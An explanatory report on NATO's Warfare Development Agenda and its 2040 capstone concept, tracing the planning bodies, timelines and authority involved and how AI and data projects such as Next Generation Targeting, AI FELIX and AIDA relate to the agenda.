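# NATO's Warfare Development Agenda and the adoption of artificial intelligence

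## The 2040 vision behind the agenda, 2019 to 2021

The Warfare Development Agenda is NATO's schedule of work to prepare its forces for war in 2040. It carries out an earlier document, the NATO Warfighting Capstone Concept of 2021 ("the capstone concept"), which sets out how those forces should fight. How closely the agenda relates to NATO's adoption of artificial intelligence is open to dispute, partly because NATO has not published the agenda's full text. In *Strategic Foresight Analysis Topics*, an article about AI, NATO Allied Command Transformation (2023) called the capstone concept a "roadmap" for innovation, but NATO's public summary of the concept (NATO, 2023) does not contain the words "artificial intelligence".

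### The bodies involved

The North Atlantic Council is NATO's highest political body, and every member country has a seat on it. The Council takes no votes. Its decisions need the agreement of all members, according to NATO's *North Atlantic Council (NAC)*, and each government keeps full responsibility for its own choices. The Military Committee, the senior military authority, is below the Council and consists of officers representing their countries' chiefs of defence. The chiefs themselves usually meet three times a year. The committee advises the Council by consensus and, according to NATO's *Military Committee* (2025), translates political decisions into military direction for two strategic commanders.

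The Supreme Allied Commander Europe heads Allied Command Operations (ACO), which plans and runs all of NATO's military operations. Its headquarters is SHAPE, near Mons in Belgium (NATO, *Allied Command Operations (ACO)*, 2024). The Supreme Allied Commander Transformation heads Allied Command Transformation (ACT), which works on future concepts, training and capabilities and has some 750 staff at its headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia. NATO's *Allied Command Transformation* (2024) traces this division to the 2002 Prague summit, when members began organising the top commands by function instead of geography. ACT also leads large parts of the NATO Defence Planning Process, the four-year cycle in which NATO sets requirements and assigns capability targets to its members.

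### One strategy, two concepts

In 2017 the chiefs of defence ordered a review of NATO's existing strategy. They signed a new NATO Military Strategy on 22 May 2019 (NATO, 2019). In *Press Statement*, Peach (2019), as chairman of the Military Committee, said that the Alliance had not agreed on one for many years. The text is classified, according to *Understanding NATO's Concept for Deterrence and Defense of the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Monaghan, Elgin and Moller, 2024). The two strategic commands then each produced a concept for carrying out the strategy.

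ACO wrote the Concept for the Deterrence and Defence of the Euro-Atlantic Area, which deals with the present. Covington, one of its main architects, writes in *NATO's Concept for Deterrence and Defence of the Euro-Atlantic Area (DDA)* that it treats all NATO territory as a single space to defend and has forces act in peacetime to keep a rival from building up an advantage. NATO approved the concept in June 2020, and it soon had practical effects. Monaghan and colleagues point out that it allows the Supreme Allied Commander Europe to deploy parts of NATO's high-readiness force in peacetime without asking the Council first. The public summary of the capstone concept gives ACT no comparable power.

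The capstone concept, ACT's half of the work, looks ahead to 2040. Barker, Brown and Joyner (2022), three US officers, write that General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, brought the proposal to the Military Committee. They compare the result to an earlier US capstone concept for joint operations. After the chiefs of defence had discussed drafts of both concepts in Ljubljana in September 2019, Dunford explained that strategy in the United States drives programmes and investment. NATO's strategy, he said, drives the Alliance's plans but only informs how individual nations develop their capabilities, according to the US Department of Defense's *NATO Chiefs Look to Alliance's Future* (2019).

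In May 2020, the chiefs reviewed what Monch's *First Virtual Meeting for NATO Military Committee* called the final draft, although ACT was still collecting outside criticism a month later. By December, NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO's Two Strategic Commanders Push Forward on Military Advice to the Alliance* (2020) presented the two concepts as complementary, with the capstone concept developing areas critical to carrying out the other. NATO's leadership adopted the capstone concept in early 2021 (NATO, 2021), and heads of state and government affirmed it at the Brussels summit that June.

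NATO normally agrees a Strategic Concept, its main political guidance, before its officers write detailed military documents. Here the Strategic Concept came last, in 2022. Monaghan and colleagues explain that members could not agree to start on a new one until 2021, so ACT drafted a vision for 2040 while the 2010 Strategic Concept, which still described a partnership with Russia, was in force.

### From "push" to "pull"

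The vision rests on NATO's forecast that future competition will be persistent, with rivals seeking advantage all the time. NATO also expects it to be simultaneous, meaning a state may trade with NATO members while attacking their networks, and boundless, because operations in cyberspace and orbit are not confined to front lines.

NATO criticises its own approach to warfare development, its term for changing the equipment, doctrine, training and procedures of its forces. It describes its usual method as a "push", in which members modernise what they already have in response to what potential adversaries do. If a rival fields a missile that outranges a member's air defences, for example, the member upgrades the battery it owns. The capstone concept recommends a "pull" instead, in which planners begin with what a commander must be able to do in 2040, work back to the projects that lead there,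 and bring the most important of them forward. NATO still intends to track a "projected threat curve" over 20 years, but it would set the direction of development according to its own ambition.

ACT cannot dictate which projects come first. NATO acknowledges in the summary that national priorities and plans drive most warfare development, and that the new scheme applies "without prejudice" to the Defence Planning Process. The capstone concept offers members a common way to arrange their work, but they decide whether to adopt it.

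The design for 2040 consists of six functions, all phrased as comparisons with an opponent:

- out-think: anticipate threats and understand the strategic environment better;
- out-excel: strive for excellence and agility, and take the initiative;
- out-fight: operate decisively across domains, together with non-military actors;
- out-pace: recognise risks, decide and act faster;
- out-partner: build lasting relationships that help both sides;
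- out-last: endure through long competition or conflict.

The public text attaches no measure to any of them, so an outsider has no way to tell whether NATO's forces are out-thinking anyone.

### The five imperatives

NATO derives five imperatives from the six functions. These are the aims that organise development work and, later, the agenda itself. The public summary defines each imperative in a sentence or two. *Mastering the Fundamentals* (Ellison, 2021) explains them most concretely. It is a sympathetic insider's account, written by a contractor at ACT's headquarters for the magazine of a NATO training centre.

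**Cognitive superiority** means understanding the environment and potential adversaries relative to NATO's own capabilities and objectives. Ellison distinguishes this from awareness, such as noticing that a rival has moved forces, because understanding includes knowing what the move means for both sides. He wants military staffs to contribute to net assessment, a systematic comparison of NATO with its rivals, so that commanders and political leaders work from the same picture. NATO included "big data" in this imperative's scope in 2021, so of the five imperatives it is the most likely to cover AI.

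**Layered resilience** is the ability to absorb shocks and fight on. Its layers are military, civil-military and civilian. Armed forces have come to depend on private companies for transport and supply, so this imperative makes the ownership of infrastructure such as ports a concern for military planners. In 2020 General Tod Wolters, then Supreme Allied Commander Europe, warned the US Congress about foreign investment in infrastructure that the military needs.

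NATO describes **influence and power projection** as shaping the environment to suit its strengths, by generating options for itself and dilemmas for adversaries. Power used to depend on geography and on where troops and ships were. Ellison argues that NATO can now also project power in cyberspace or in orbit, and that commanders should be able to offer political leaders options in every domain, from non-lethal measures to lethal force.

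**Cross-domain command** requires commanders to understand all the domains together and act quickly. Ellison gives the example of military careers, in which officers typically rise within a single service and encounter the other domains late. He thinks this model "may be less viable" in future and recommends demanding wargames in which developing leaders can fail and learn.

**Integrated multi-domain defence** means protecting NATO's ability to decide and act against threats from any domain. Nuclear forces and air and missile defences are always available, but political and military decisions determine when much of the conventional force is available. Ellison proposes a more persistent defence posture and agreements that would let NATO draw on national forces outside its command.

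Multi-domain operations combine these aims, though the idea was still tentative in 2021. Ellison describes them as coordinating activities in more than one domain (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace), along with non-military means, to produce simultaneous effects. For example, a ship deployment, a cyber operation and a diplomatic message might all affect a rival's leaders on the same day. The combination would give NATO an advantage without superiority in every domain, but NATO would have to accept some risk in some domains some of the time. Ellison also notes that the more tightly a headquarters synchronises these activities, the less freedom local commanders have to respond to their own situation.

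### The Hague symposium

ACT discussed the draft concept with outside experts on 30 June 2020, at a closed meeting organised with a Dutch think tank and the Netherlands Defence Academy. According to The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies' *Expert Symposium NATO Warfighting Capstone Concept* (2020), ACT wanted critical feedback before presenting the concept to the chiefs of defence. The experts worked from an unclassified paper outlining ideas under consideration. *The NATO Warfighting Capstone Concept* (Zilincik, Vorm and Wiltenburg, 2021) reports the discussion without naming speakers, so it is unclear how many of the experts shared any one view.

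Participants doubted that a capstone concept, with its logical hierarchy, suited something as shapeless as war, and suggested a set of guiding principles that commanders could apply flexibly. They also warned against planning for one future when many were possible. A forecast made at the meeting supports that warning. Someone argued that wars were less likely in Europe than in the Middle East, and twenty months later Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

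The draft stressed the technical opportunities for cognitive superiority, but the experts replied that NATO should not overemphasise technology at the expense of people. Machines could collect and process growing volumes of data, but educated teams from several disciplines would have to interpret the results. Adversaries might copy the machines but would find it much harder to copy a culture of free argument. The experts expected the amount of information to make command harder in some respects and better reconnaissance to make it easier in others.

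Participants were most pessimistic about resilience, and they judged all three of its layers to be in poor condition. Forces lacked modern command and communications systems, and much of the civilian infrastructure for moving heavy units across Europe had disappeared since the Cold War. Zilincik and colleagues concluded that the concept was only a starting point and that NATO needed to commit real resources to it. Members control most of those resources, so this outside assessment identified the same limit that Dunford had.

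### Data, technology and the question of AI

Six critical enablers (data, technology, agility, people, preparation and integration) support all five imperatives. Agility mostly means procurement that keeps pace with innovation led by commercial firms. The people enabler covers recruiting, training and retaining staff, including leaders who can cope with "data-centric technology". Preparation means wargames, experiments and realistic exercises. Integration means relationships with partner countries, international organisations and industry that function from "day zero" of a crisis.

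Data and technology bear most directly on AI. On data, NATO writes that its forces must strive for "fully data-enabled warfare development and employment". This requires sharing more information and intelligence across the Alliance and combining many sources. The stated purpose is to improve the handling of data and "advanced analytics" in military-strategic decision-making, so the passage is about headquarters more than weapons. On technology, NATO wants to make more effective use of emerging and disruptive technologies in warfighting and to defend against their use by others. It asks members to share intelligence about new technologies and to watch for scientific and industrial developments. Neither passage contains a deadline, a budget or a named system.

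The summary does not mention AI, machine learning or autonomy by name, but ACT's planners had not necessarily overlooked the subject. In a 2020 speech reported by NATO Allied Command Transformation (2023), Rear Admiral Tammen listed AI among seven emerging and disruptive technologies that the command treated as priorities. In December 2020 General André Lanata, then head of ACT, wrote the foreword to *NATO-Mation* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2020), a research paper on leadership in the age of AI. NATO's term "emerging and disruptive technologies" therefore includes AI, and the unpublished concept may well discuss it openly. The summary's passage on data also describes something most military AI would need, since machine-learning systems depend on shared data of good quality.

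The summary does not support the stronger claim that the 2021 vision committed NATO to adopting AI, because a phrase that covers seven technologies sets no goal for any one of them. "Advanced analytics" cannot safely be read as a synonym for AI either, since Tammen's list gave "big data and advanced analytics" as a separate item. The unclassified 2020 paper had used the same wording, urging NATO to "master big data and advanced analytics".

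NATO was handling AI separately from the capstone concept. Tammen presented the concept and the advice on emerging technologies as two distinct topics. At the Brussels summit in June 2021, members committed both to implementing the concept and to adopting emerging technologies. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Allies Affirm Transformative Agenda at NATO Summit* (2021) described these as two initiatives, with ACT playing a leading role in each. Difesa Online reported that defence ministers approved NATO's first AI strategy, as a separate document, on 21 October 2021.

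## The agenda of 2022: contents, timetable and authority

General Philippe Lavigne, who had succeeded Lanata as head of ACT, presented the agenda to the Military Committee and the North Atlantic Council in February 2022, four months after ministers approved the AI strategy. ACT expected the Military Committee to endorse it "in the coming weeks", according to its article of 29 March, *The Alliance’s Warfare Development Agenda* (2022). The exact date of approval is not public, but ACT dates it to 2022 on its page about the agenda. Writers who give 2023 have probably confused the agenda with the capstone concept's public summary, which appeared that year.

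### From imperatives to yearly plans

ACT describes the agenda as a planning tool that aligns the development work of NATO's own bodies with that of its members. The five imperatives are at the top, and the six critical enablers cut across them. The lines of delivery, which are the specific strands of work, are below these. NATO writes that members, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, operational commanders and headquarters staff helped ACT develop the lines of delivery.

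The lines appear to fall into two groups. "Jump Starters" mostly concern understanding the operating environment better. "Chiefs of Defence Priorities" mostly concern connecting forces so that they can conduct multi-domain operations. ACT's sentence introducing these names is garbled and could mean that all the lines are "Jump Starters", but two groups seem likelier because the descriptions differ.

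Each year ACT writes a Warfare Development Plan, which turns the agenda into tasks. The plan sets outcomes, objectives for individual directorates, and outputs. In a hypothetical plan, the outcome might be that commanders can direct forces in all five domains together, the objective might be for one directorate to finish a command concept by December, and the output would be the concept. According to ACT, the plan steers the programme of work across its headquarters and subordinate commands. It therefore directs ACT's staff, not national ministries. ACT calls the outcomes "measurable", but the measures are not public.

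At ACT's conference on warfare development in Norfolk in December 2023, Vice Admiral Guy Robinson, ACT's chief of staff, presented the Warfare Development Plan to members, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Alliance Warfare Development Conference 2023 Report*. Delegates also discussed a draft concept for cross-domain command. The draft contained a problem statement (current methods of command do not fully support planning and acting across all domains), a vision, a definition of "orchestration" and twelve considerations for command in 2040. A revision after the discussion added "constant technological change" to the problem statement. Nearly two years after Lavigne presented the agenda, the work on one of its five imperatives consisted of a draft text. The general in charge thought that NATO should revise even the finished concept every five to seven years.

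### The known lines of delivery

The agenda began with ten lines of delivery, according to Molmer, Barker and colleagues (2022), in *Ensuring Stability in North America and the Euro-Atlantic Region*. They name three:

- Multi-Domain Escalation Management coordinates military action with diplomatic, informational and economic measures, in order to control or reduce tension with an adversary. The four authors, all US officers, thought that NATO, the EU and others were already doing this informally over Ukraine.
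- Long-Term Military Strategic Shaping explores a range of possible futures, without trying to predict one, so that military advice to political leaders takes more of the possible effects into account. The officers suggest that such work might have helped to deter Russia from invading Ukraine, which is speculation.
- Net Assessment is the comparison with rivals that Ellison had recommended.

Public sources do not confirm the other seven, though they suggest some candidates. ACT built its 2023 conference around the lines of delivery, with sessions on the future operating environment, cross-domain command, partnerships and experimentation. The experimentation session covered TALOS, an ACT project to plan NATO's wargames and experiments on a rolling five-year schedule and to remove the legal and financial obstacles that keep companies out of them. But the programme is not simply a list of the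 lines, because another session covered the Defence Planning Process, which is older than the agenda.

Two later concepts also correspond closely to imperatives. Small Wars Journal describes NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept of 2025 as recently approved. *Alliance Warfare Development Conference 2025 Advances Speed, Agility, and Continuous Adaptation* (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2025) reports that a concept for layered resilience was still in development in December 2025. Neither source calls them lines of delivery. NATO Allied Command Transformation's 2024 report on a conference about multi-domain operations urged faster progress in "various delivery lines".

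None of the three confirmed lines is specifically about AI or data, though analysts working on Net Assessment could use both. One of the seven unconfirmed lines may be about AI, but the public record does not show that the agenda originally included one.

### Five-year increments and a horizon of 2040

The agenda looks twenty years ahead, and ACT carries it out in five-year increments. Each year the Supreme Allied Commander Transformation gives members an assessment of progress and approaching milestones. Molmer and colleagues write that NATO does not plan for some lines to be fully operational until 2040.

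The first increment ends in 2027 if counted from the agenda's approval. As far as open sources show, NATO had not announced a second increment or a revised agenda by early December 2026. ACT's undated page still calls the 2022 version "current", and its account of the December 2025 conference does not mention a successor. The existing agenda remains in effect. NATO (2026) describes its new digital strategy as advancing the agenda, and UK Defence Journal's *NATO warfare hub maps five year plan for future exercises* reports that the Joint Warfare Centre, a NATO training centre in Norway, designed its latest five-year plan partly to align with the agenda.

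ACT describes the increments as "closely linked" to the Defence Planning Process, but that process runs on a four-year cycle. A new increment and a new planning cycle both begin in 2027. If their lengths stay the same, they will not start together again until 2047, after the agenda's target date. ACT does not explain on its public pages how it handles the mismatch.

### Who can compel whom

ACT manages the agenda under the Military Committee's control and the Council's oversight. It can tell its own staff to write a concept or run an experiment, but it cannot tell the German army to buy anything. The Committee and the Council cannot do so either without Germany's consent. Lapsley and Vandier (2025) acknowledge in *Why NATO's Defence Planning Process will transform the Alliance* that NATO "has no power to compel its members" to spend on defence. At the time, Angus Lapsley was NATO's assistant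 secretary general for defence policy and planning, and Admiral Pierre Vandier was the head of ACT.

NATO influences its members' forces mainly through the Defence Planning Process. Members approve one another's capability targets by "consensus minus one", so a government cannot veto its own target if all the others support it. Defence ministers then agree to take the targets into national planning. The public description of the agenda contains nothing similar to the consensus-minus-one rule.

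Every two years each government completes a survey of its forces, plans and spending. NATO's civilian International Staff writes an assessment, in which the two strategic commands state how the country's plans affect the Supreme Allied Commander Europe's ability to carry out his missions. The other members then examine the assessment. NATO describes no penalty for falling short, so the pressure comes from the other members.

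ACT leads the work on requirements in this process and drafts the first version of each member's targets, so it can carry ideas from the agenda into national plans. It is hard to establish how often it does so. NATO says only that the capstone concept "informs, over time" the planning of NATO and its members.

At the 2023 conference, delegates expected the concept for multi-domain operations to drive change in defence planning. ACT also described members as "customers" whose existing plans and commitments it had to respect. Russia's war had meanwhile given the planners the more urgent task of deriving requirements from NATO's new operational plans, which rest on the current threat and the forces available today. ACT listed balancing those demands with the longer term, which most of the agenda concerns, as a challenge for the cycle.

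### How long an AI requirement could wait

The Defence Planning Process has five steps. The cycle that began in 2023 shows how long they take:

1. Political guidance. Members define the number, scale and nature of the operations NATO should be able to conduct, known as its Level of Ambition. Defence ministers approved the guidance in February 2023, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation.
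2. Requirements. ACT, supported by ACO, draws up a single list of the capabilities those operations need, called the Minimum Capability Requirements. The list was due in early 2024.
3. Targets. ACT drafts a package of targets for each member, based on a fair share of the total. After consultations the International Staff takes over. Ministers agreed the targets on 5 June 2025, as OSW's *NATO summit in The Hague* (2025) records.
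4. Implementation. NATO helps members to meet their targets, for example through multinational projects. This work is continuous.
5. Review. The International Staff leads an assessment of progress twice in each cycle.

The next guidance is due in 2027. Its main subjects are the lessons of the war in Ukraine and the reduction of the US role, according to La Lettre's *NATO rethinks its strategic plan to tackle the Russian threat* (2026). Talks had begun by November 2026. The draft at that time would have had members provide for either a major war in Europe or several smaller crisis missions, instead of both at once. *НАТО змінює правила планування військового потенціалу* (2026), from the Ukrainian news digest h.ua, reported that members expected to agree the guidance by February and approve new capability requirements by 2029. The 2029 date fits the declaration of the 2025 summit in The Hague,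 which promised to review defence spending that year in light of "updated capability targets", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NATO members sign up for more spending*.

Suppose that in July 2025, a month after ministers agreed the last targets, ACT's staff had concluded that every member needed AI software to tell attack drones from decoys. They could have argued for it in the guidance of 2027. If the next cycle takes as long as the last one, the software would enter the list of requirements in early 2028 and become a national target around the middle of 2029, almost four years after the staff identified the need. A proposal made just before the guidance would move faster, but the last cycle still took 28 months from guidance to targets. Governments would then have to fund and buy the software. Lapsley and Vandier write that Russia brings new capabilities to the battlefield in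 innovation cycles as short as twelve weeks, about seventeen of which would fit into four years.

The strategic commands can avoid the wait by defining a requirement for a particular capability outside the normal cycle. NATO is also changing how it words targets. It used to count platforms and people, but now increasingly asks members to show that they can achieve an effect.

Lapsley and Vandier give the example of an armoured brigade, for which NATO's template sets the numbers of tanks, guns and rocket launchers. A member might decide that a different mix, perhaps with more drones, would work better on the terrain it has to defend. If ACT's modelling and simulation confirm this, NATO can accept the mix as meeting the target. By the same logic, a member could use AI to meet a target that ministers agreed before the software existed. The two officials cite Britain's Project ASGARD, a software-driven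 system that uses drones to find and strike targets, as an example of the new approaches members are presenting.

A government can also buy military AI without a NATO target. The long cycle mainly limits NATO's ability to ask all its members for the same AI capability. This limit matters most where members' systems have to work together.

### The officers' critique of 2022

The most detailed public criticism of the agenda comes from the four US officers who named the three lines of delivery. They published it in September 2022 through a US military centre. One of them, Lieutenant Colonel Jeff Barker, was military assistant to the deputy chief of staff for strategic plans at ACT. They wanted to persuade the United States to lead the lines on escalation management and strategic shaping, and their criticism concerns what would get in the way.

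NATO wanted individual nations to lead lines of delivery but had not defined what a lead nation does. The officers proposed borrowing the term "coordinating authority" from ACO's concept for deterrence and defence, in which a headquarters holds this authority when it synchronises activities in its area. ACT would keep control of the whole agenda, and a lead nation would coordinate the research, development and implementation plan for its own line. The officers wanted the national teams to work inside ACT, close to NATO's leadership, because ACO's headquarters were busy with current operations and had no staff for long-term projects.

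Staffing those teams was a harder problem. The Council approves permanent posts in NATO's command structure, and Molmer and colleagues write that approval could take more than five years. A request made on the day the agenda began could therefore still be pending when the first increment ended. The alternatives were contractors and staff on loan from national governments, and the officers expected most of the extra people to come from the lead nation. If they were right, the agenda depends on governments for its staff as well as for the forces it is meant to develop.

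They also called for a "red team", a group that challenges a plan's assumptions. Because some lines ran to 2040, they considered it an "absolute requirement" that someone keep asking what NATO was missing, look for new lines and check that the old ones were still relevant. A line planned around the AI of 2022, for instance, would need checking long before its deadline.

It is unclear whether NATO ever replied to the officers, but some of ACT's later work is relevant to their concerns. In 2022 Lavigne revived ACT's studies of future trends after a six-year gap, and ACT began a study of the future operating environment, partly to update the assumptions in the capstone concept. ACT's own staff led the study, with contributions from members and partners, which makes it a weaker check than a team appointed to find fault. Slow approvals also remained a problem in other areas. In its account of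 the December 2025 conference, ACT conceded that systems built for slow, linear development "can unintentionally create friction" when software needs frequent updates.

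## How AI and data entered the work, 2023 to 2025

AI appears most clearly in the agenda's work on command. In the draft concept for cross-domain command, which delegates discussed in Norfolk in December 2023, AI is an ordinary part of NATO's command networks by 2040. ACT has also built or planned AI tools for its own staff, for intelligence analysts and for the Council, but it has publicly tied few of them to the agenda.

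### Command by "orchestration"

In the draft's problem statement, ACT's planners wrote that current methods of command lacked agility, integration across domains and the ability to survive in contested conditions. They wanted NATO to move from a commander-centred approach towards "orchestration". NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Alliance Warfare Development Conference 2023* (2024) defines this as arranging and coordinating military activities across domains, in line with the commander's intent, so that their effects converge. Orchestration relies on mission command, in which a commander sets the aim and subordinates decide how to reach it. For example, a commander who wanted to keep a strait open would state that aim, and a ship's captain, an air unit and a cyber team would work out their parts together instead of waiting for separate orders.

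The planners also expected that by 2040 a common mission network would connect every level of command and a "5G-like" network would reach tactical units. Command networks would include AI, decision aids, advanced data analytics and autonomous capabilities. The forecast included no budget, named system or interim date. ACT published a nearly identical text that month as *Next Generation Command and Control* (2023), without the 2040 date.

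ACT presented technology as only part of the answer. The planners opened their paper with a quotation from the military historian Martin van Creveld, who argued that advances in command have often come from recognising the limits of technology and finding ways around them. In another session, delegates wanted forces that could still fight when an enemy disrupted their systems. They also warned that Western ethical and legal rules on AI could constrain its use.

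AI also complicates mission command. A network that shows a local unit the whole battle also shows headquarters everything the unit does, so senior officers could use it to supervise more closely. Ellison noted in 2021 that tight synchronisation reduces local freedom.

NATO kept working on the draft Cross-Domain Command concept into 2025. The NATO Space Centre of Excellence's *Cross-Domain Command Concept Wargame* describes a 2024 game in La Spezia, Italy, about what multi-domain operations mean for decision-making. The Military Committee was reviewing the concept in August 2025, according to ACT's *Orchestrating Transformation* (2025). In the same article, NATO itself links the concept to the agenda, describing a NATO-accredited centre in Utrecht as guiding the concept's implementation "as part of the Warfare Development Agenda".

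Before the review had finished, the Utrecht centre's invitation to a conference that November called the concept the framework for changing how NATO commands (NATO C2COE, 2025). ACT later listed cross-domain command among its conceptual work of 2025 in *Interoperability* (2026), but did not mention approval by the Military Committee. It is therefore unclear whether members have formally accepted the concept.

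Next Generation Targeting is the ACT project that comes closest to the forecast for 2040. It would use AI modules and shared data to connect command systems that members already own. ACT wants it to cut the time from information to decision by more than half, but has not published how long this takes now, so outsiders cannot check whether the project meets that goal. In autumn 2025, ACT's Adoption Board chose it as one of its Beacon Projects, which are meant to move urgently needed capabilities into use. *Next Generation Targeting Helps NATO Move Faster from Information to Decision* (2026) lists trials in June, September and October 2026.

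If the project succeeds, NATO will have AI in its command networks well before 2040. The project and the cross-domain concept have similar aims, but the project entered ACT's programme through a selection board, and ACT's announcement mentions neither the concept nor the agenda. Any claim that the project carries out the concept is therefore an inference.

### The 2030 target

On its project page, NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT) justifies Next Generation Targeting by a different goal, an Alliance able to conduct multi-domain operations by 2030. NATO approved its concept for these operations on 19 May 2023. In 2024, ACT reported on a conference where a speaker said that it was developing them through the agenda and a first implementation roadmap. Projects that support multi-domain operations, including Next Generation Targeting, are therefore indirectly linked to the agenda.

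ACT does not explain on its public pages who chose 2030. The date most likely comes from NATO's digital transformation programme, which is separate from the agenda. ACT lists digital transformation, data-driven work and multi-domain operations together as goals for 2030, and NATO's *Data Strategy for the Alliance* sets its own target for the same year. By then NATO wants members to exchange good-quality data through a shared system and staff to know how to use it. The 2030 deadline for ACT's AI projects is ten years earlier than the agenda's.

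### Cognitive superiority: from understanding to speed

In 2021, cognitive superiority meant understanding the environment and potential adversaries. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the main public account by NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT) of its AI work, describes cognitive superiority as the ability to "think, decide, and act faster and more effectively" than adversaries. The capstone concept had treated fast decisions as a separate function, called out-pace. ACT did not announce a new definition, and the change may just be loose wording in a public article.

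The difference between speed and understanding still affects how one judges an AI tool, because a headquarters can act faster on a misreading of its adversary. Staff can time how long a report takes to reach a commander, but they would find it much harder to show that the commander understands the adversary better.

ACT uses the newer wording for an upgrade of NATO's intelligence systems. When complete, the upgrade would give analysts AI tools that recognise objects in images, detect changes between images and map relationships. Two other projects would serve the imperative, though ACT connects them to it less directly.

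**The political-military decision aid.** Political-Military Assisted Decision Making would help the Council and the staffs that advise it. The idea is older than the agenda. ACT's *Revolutionizing NATO Decision-Making* (2023) traces it to the 2019 London summit, where the Council recognised that a tool could help it sort through complex decisions. The Military Committee approved the operational requirement in July 2022. When ACT asked governments, companies and universities for ideas in *Request for Information RFI-ACT-SACT-23-134* (2023), it described handling a crisis as "a largely manual process" and planned three phases of development:

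1. Situation sensing: the system collects and manages data.
2. Situational awareness and understanding: it turns the data into a picture of what is happening.
3. Cognitive advantage: predictive software helps users develop and test possible responses.

The second phase corresponds to cognitive superiority as NATO defined it in 2021. The third goes further, into forecasting and choosing.

The system would draw on open sources, older NATO systems and reference works such as Janes and Wikipedia. It would store this information as a graph, a network of facts joined by labelled links, and compare new information with a model of NATO's interests. Logical rules would let it draw conclusions that no single source contains. For example, one source might record that a company owns a port, a second that a rival government controls the company, and a third that NATO plans to land supplies there. The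 system could infer that the rival has some influence over a supply route and alert an analyst. Staff would assess the risk and prepare options, and the Council would choose among them.

ACT hopes that the tool will also help the Council to reach consensus. It could help where governments disagree because they have different information, but much less where they have different interests, since having the same information does not settle who should bear the cost of a response. The tool's sources are another weakness because they include Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, including a hostile intelligence service. ACT expects analysts to set standards for the truth and consistency of data, but its request does not specify them.

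In *Insights from NATO Learning, M&S, and Decision Making Programmes* (2024), Banks, then a colonel at ACT, scheduled a first proof of concept for October 2024, initial capability for 2026 and full capability for 2028. On that timetable, NATO would have the complete tool nine years after the Council recognised the need. As far as open sources show, NATO had not announced even the initial capability by early December 2026.

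The information environment assessment tool is software that would monitor public debate for NATO's communications staff. It would estimate the mood of messages, group those that repeat the same story and map how they spread between communities. If a rumour about NATO troops began to circulate near a base, for example, staff could see which groups were repeating it before deciding whether to respond. ACT describes this as the "understand" function of strategic communications, which is close to the 2021 definition.

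NATO's secretary general made the Information Environment Assessment tool a high priority at the Madrid summit in 2022. By early 2023 the Military Committee had endorsed a programme plan, according to ACT's *Information Environment Assessment Capability Programme Plan Initiated* (2023). In February 2026 two companies, Brandwatch and Blackbird.AI, announced that NATO's communications agency had selected their consortium to supply the tool, according to *Brandwatch and Blackbird.AI to deliver advanced IEAC to NATO* (2026), a post by the British trade association ADS. The announcement came more than three and a half years after the summit, despite the secretary general's backing.

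NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT) has since looked for more autonomous software in the same field. Its *Innovation Challenge 2026-1* (2026) invited proposals for "agentic AI for cognitive warfare". Agentic AI can carry out a series of steps towards a goal with limited supervision.

### Little on layered resilience

Public sources contain almost nothing about AI under layered resilience. ACT included the imperative in its 2025 conceptual work, but its January 2026 review of that work does not mention AI. Some of the tools for cognitive superiority could help with resilience. The decision aid should detect hybrid attacks, which may include sabotage of civilian infrastructure, and ACT expects the information tool to protect "trust, unity, and resilience". ACT does not connect either project to the imperative.

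### The Data Exploitation Programme

The most explicit link between the agenda and AI is in a one-page fact sheet. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Joint Force Development Experimentation & Wargaming Branch 2023 Fact Sheet* (2023) describes data exploitation as "data science, machine learning, AI" and credits the agenda with establishing a Data Exploitation Programme as a "jump starter", ACT's name for some or all of the lines of delivery. The programme is therefore probably one of the seven lines that Molmer and colleagues left unnamed in 2022. If so, AI was part of the agenda's work on data by 2023.

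The programme is based on a separate policy, NATO's *Data Exploitation Framework Policy*, which covers civilian and political bodies as well as military ones. In it, NATO asks leaders and users to focus on a set of priority uses. The accompanying strategic plan calls for a single secure data environment across the Alliance. According to the fact sheet, the agenda is a way to carry out this policy on the military side.

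Much of the programme's work is preparation for AI. Allied Command Transformation (ACT) and Allied Command Operations (ACO) identify practical needs, encourage members to share data responsibly and try to make NATO's systems compatible. If one country records fuel in litres and another in gallons without marking the units, software trained on both sets of records will forecast poorly, however advanced it is. NATO is also building an Alliance Data Sharing Ecosystem, which would join separate stores of data on logistics, intelligence and other subjects. ACT reports that pilot projects have begun.

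In 2023 ACT planned an experiment to validate its plan for putting data at the centre of its headquarters and of NATO's other bodies. It classed the experiment under cognitive superiority. The fact sheet gives no criteria for judging whether the plan had succeeded or failed.

### AI FELIX and AIDA

ACT's best-documented AI tool, AI FELIX, does clerical work. Formal letters and reports arrive at a registry called the Command Read Board, where staff used to record each document's author, classification and subject before forwarding it to the right team. The tool does most of this automatically for hundreds of documents a day. It combines fixed rules with machine learning from tens of thousands of earlier documents. ACT has also used it to label old files, which makes the archive easier to search.

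The tool grew out of a proposal that won ACT's Innovation Challenge. Simon Purton, who calls himself one of the tool's parents, told the NATO Joint Warfare Centre (2025) that he entered it after asking leaders at ACT's headquarters to fund an AI experiment, but he "couldn't really get any traction".

ACT says AI FELIX cut processing time by 80%. CGI, the technology company that worked with NATO on the tool, reports a drop from between five and ten minutes per document to 27 seconds, which is a cut of more than 90%. Neither explains how it measured the time, and they may have timed different parts of the process. ACT also says the tool labels documents better than people do, but it publishes no error rate. Errors could matter more than speed here, since a wrong classification label might expose a secret document or hide an urgent one.

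In April 2025, ACT forecast that AI FELIX would support over 20,000 people. CGI says the system could grow to support 30,000, and that NATO has installed it at 27 locations in the command structure. *Accelerating secure decision-making and collaboration across NATO with AI*, an undated CGI account, describes the tool as working within NATO's secure environment. Neither CGI page shows how many people used it in 2026.

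AIDA answers questions in ordinary language on NATO's classified network. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches hundreds of thousands of files for passages related to the question and a language model uses them to write an answer that cites the files. ACT writes that this method ensures accuracy, but that claim is too strong, because the system can misinterpret a passage or miss the relevant file. Officers can find such mistakes more easily by checking the answer against the cited files.

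ACT plans for AIDA to draft documents and eventually to give each staff officer a team of AI agents that do research and write briefings. In April 2025, ACT published neither an accuracy test nor the number of users, and open sources do not show what has happened to AIDA since.

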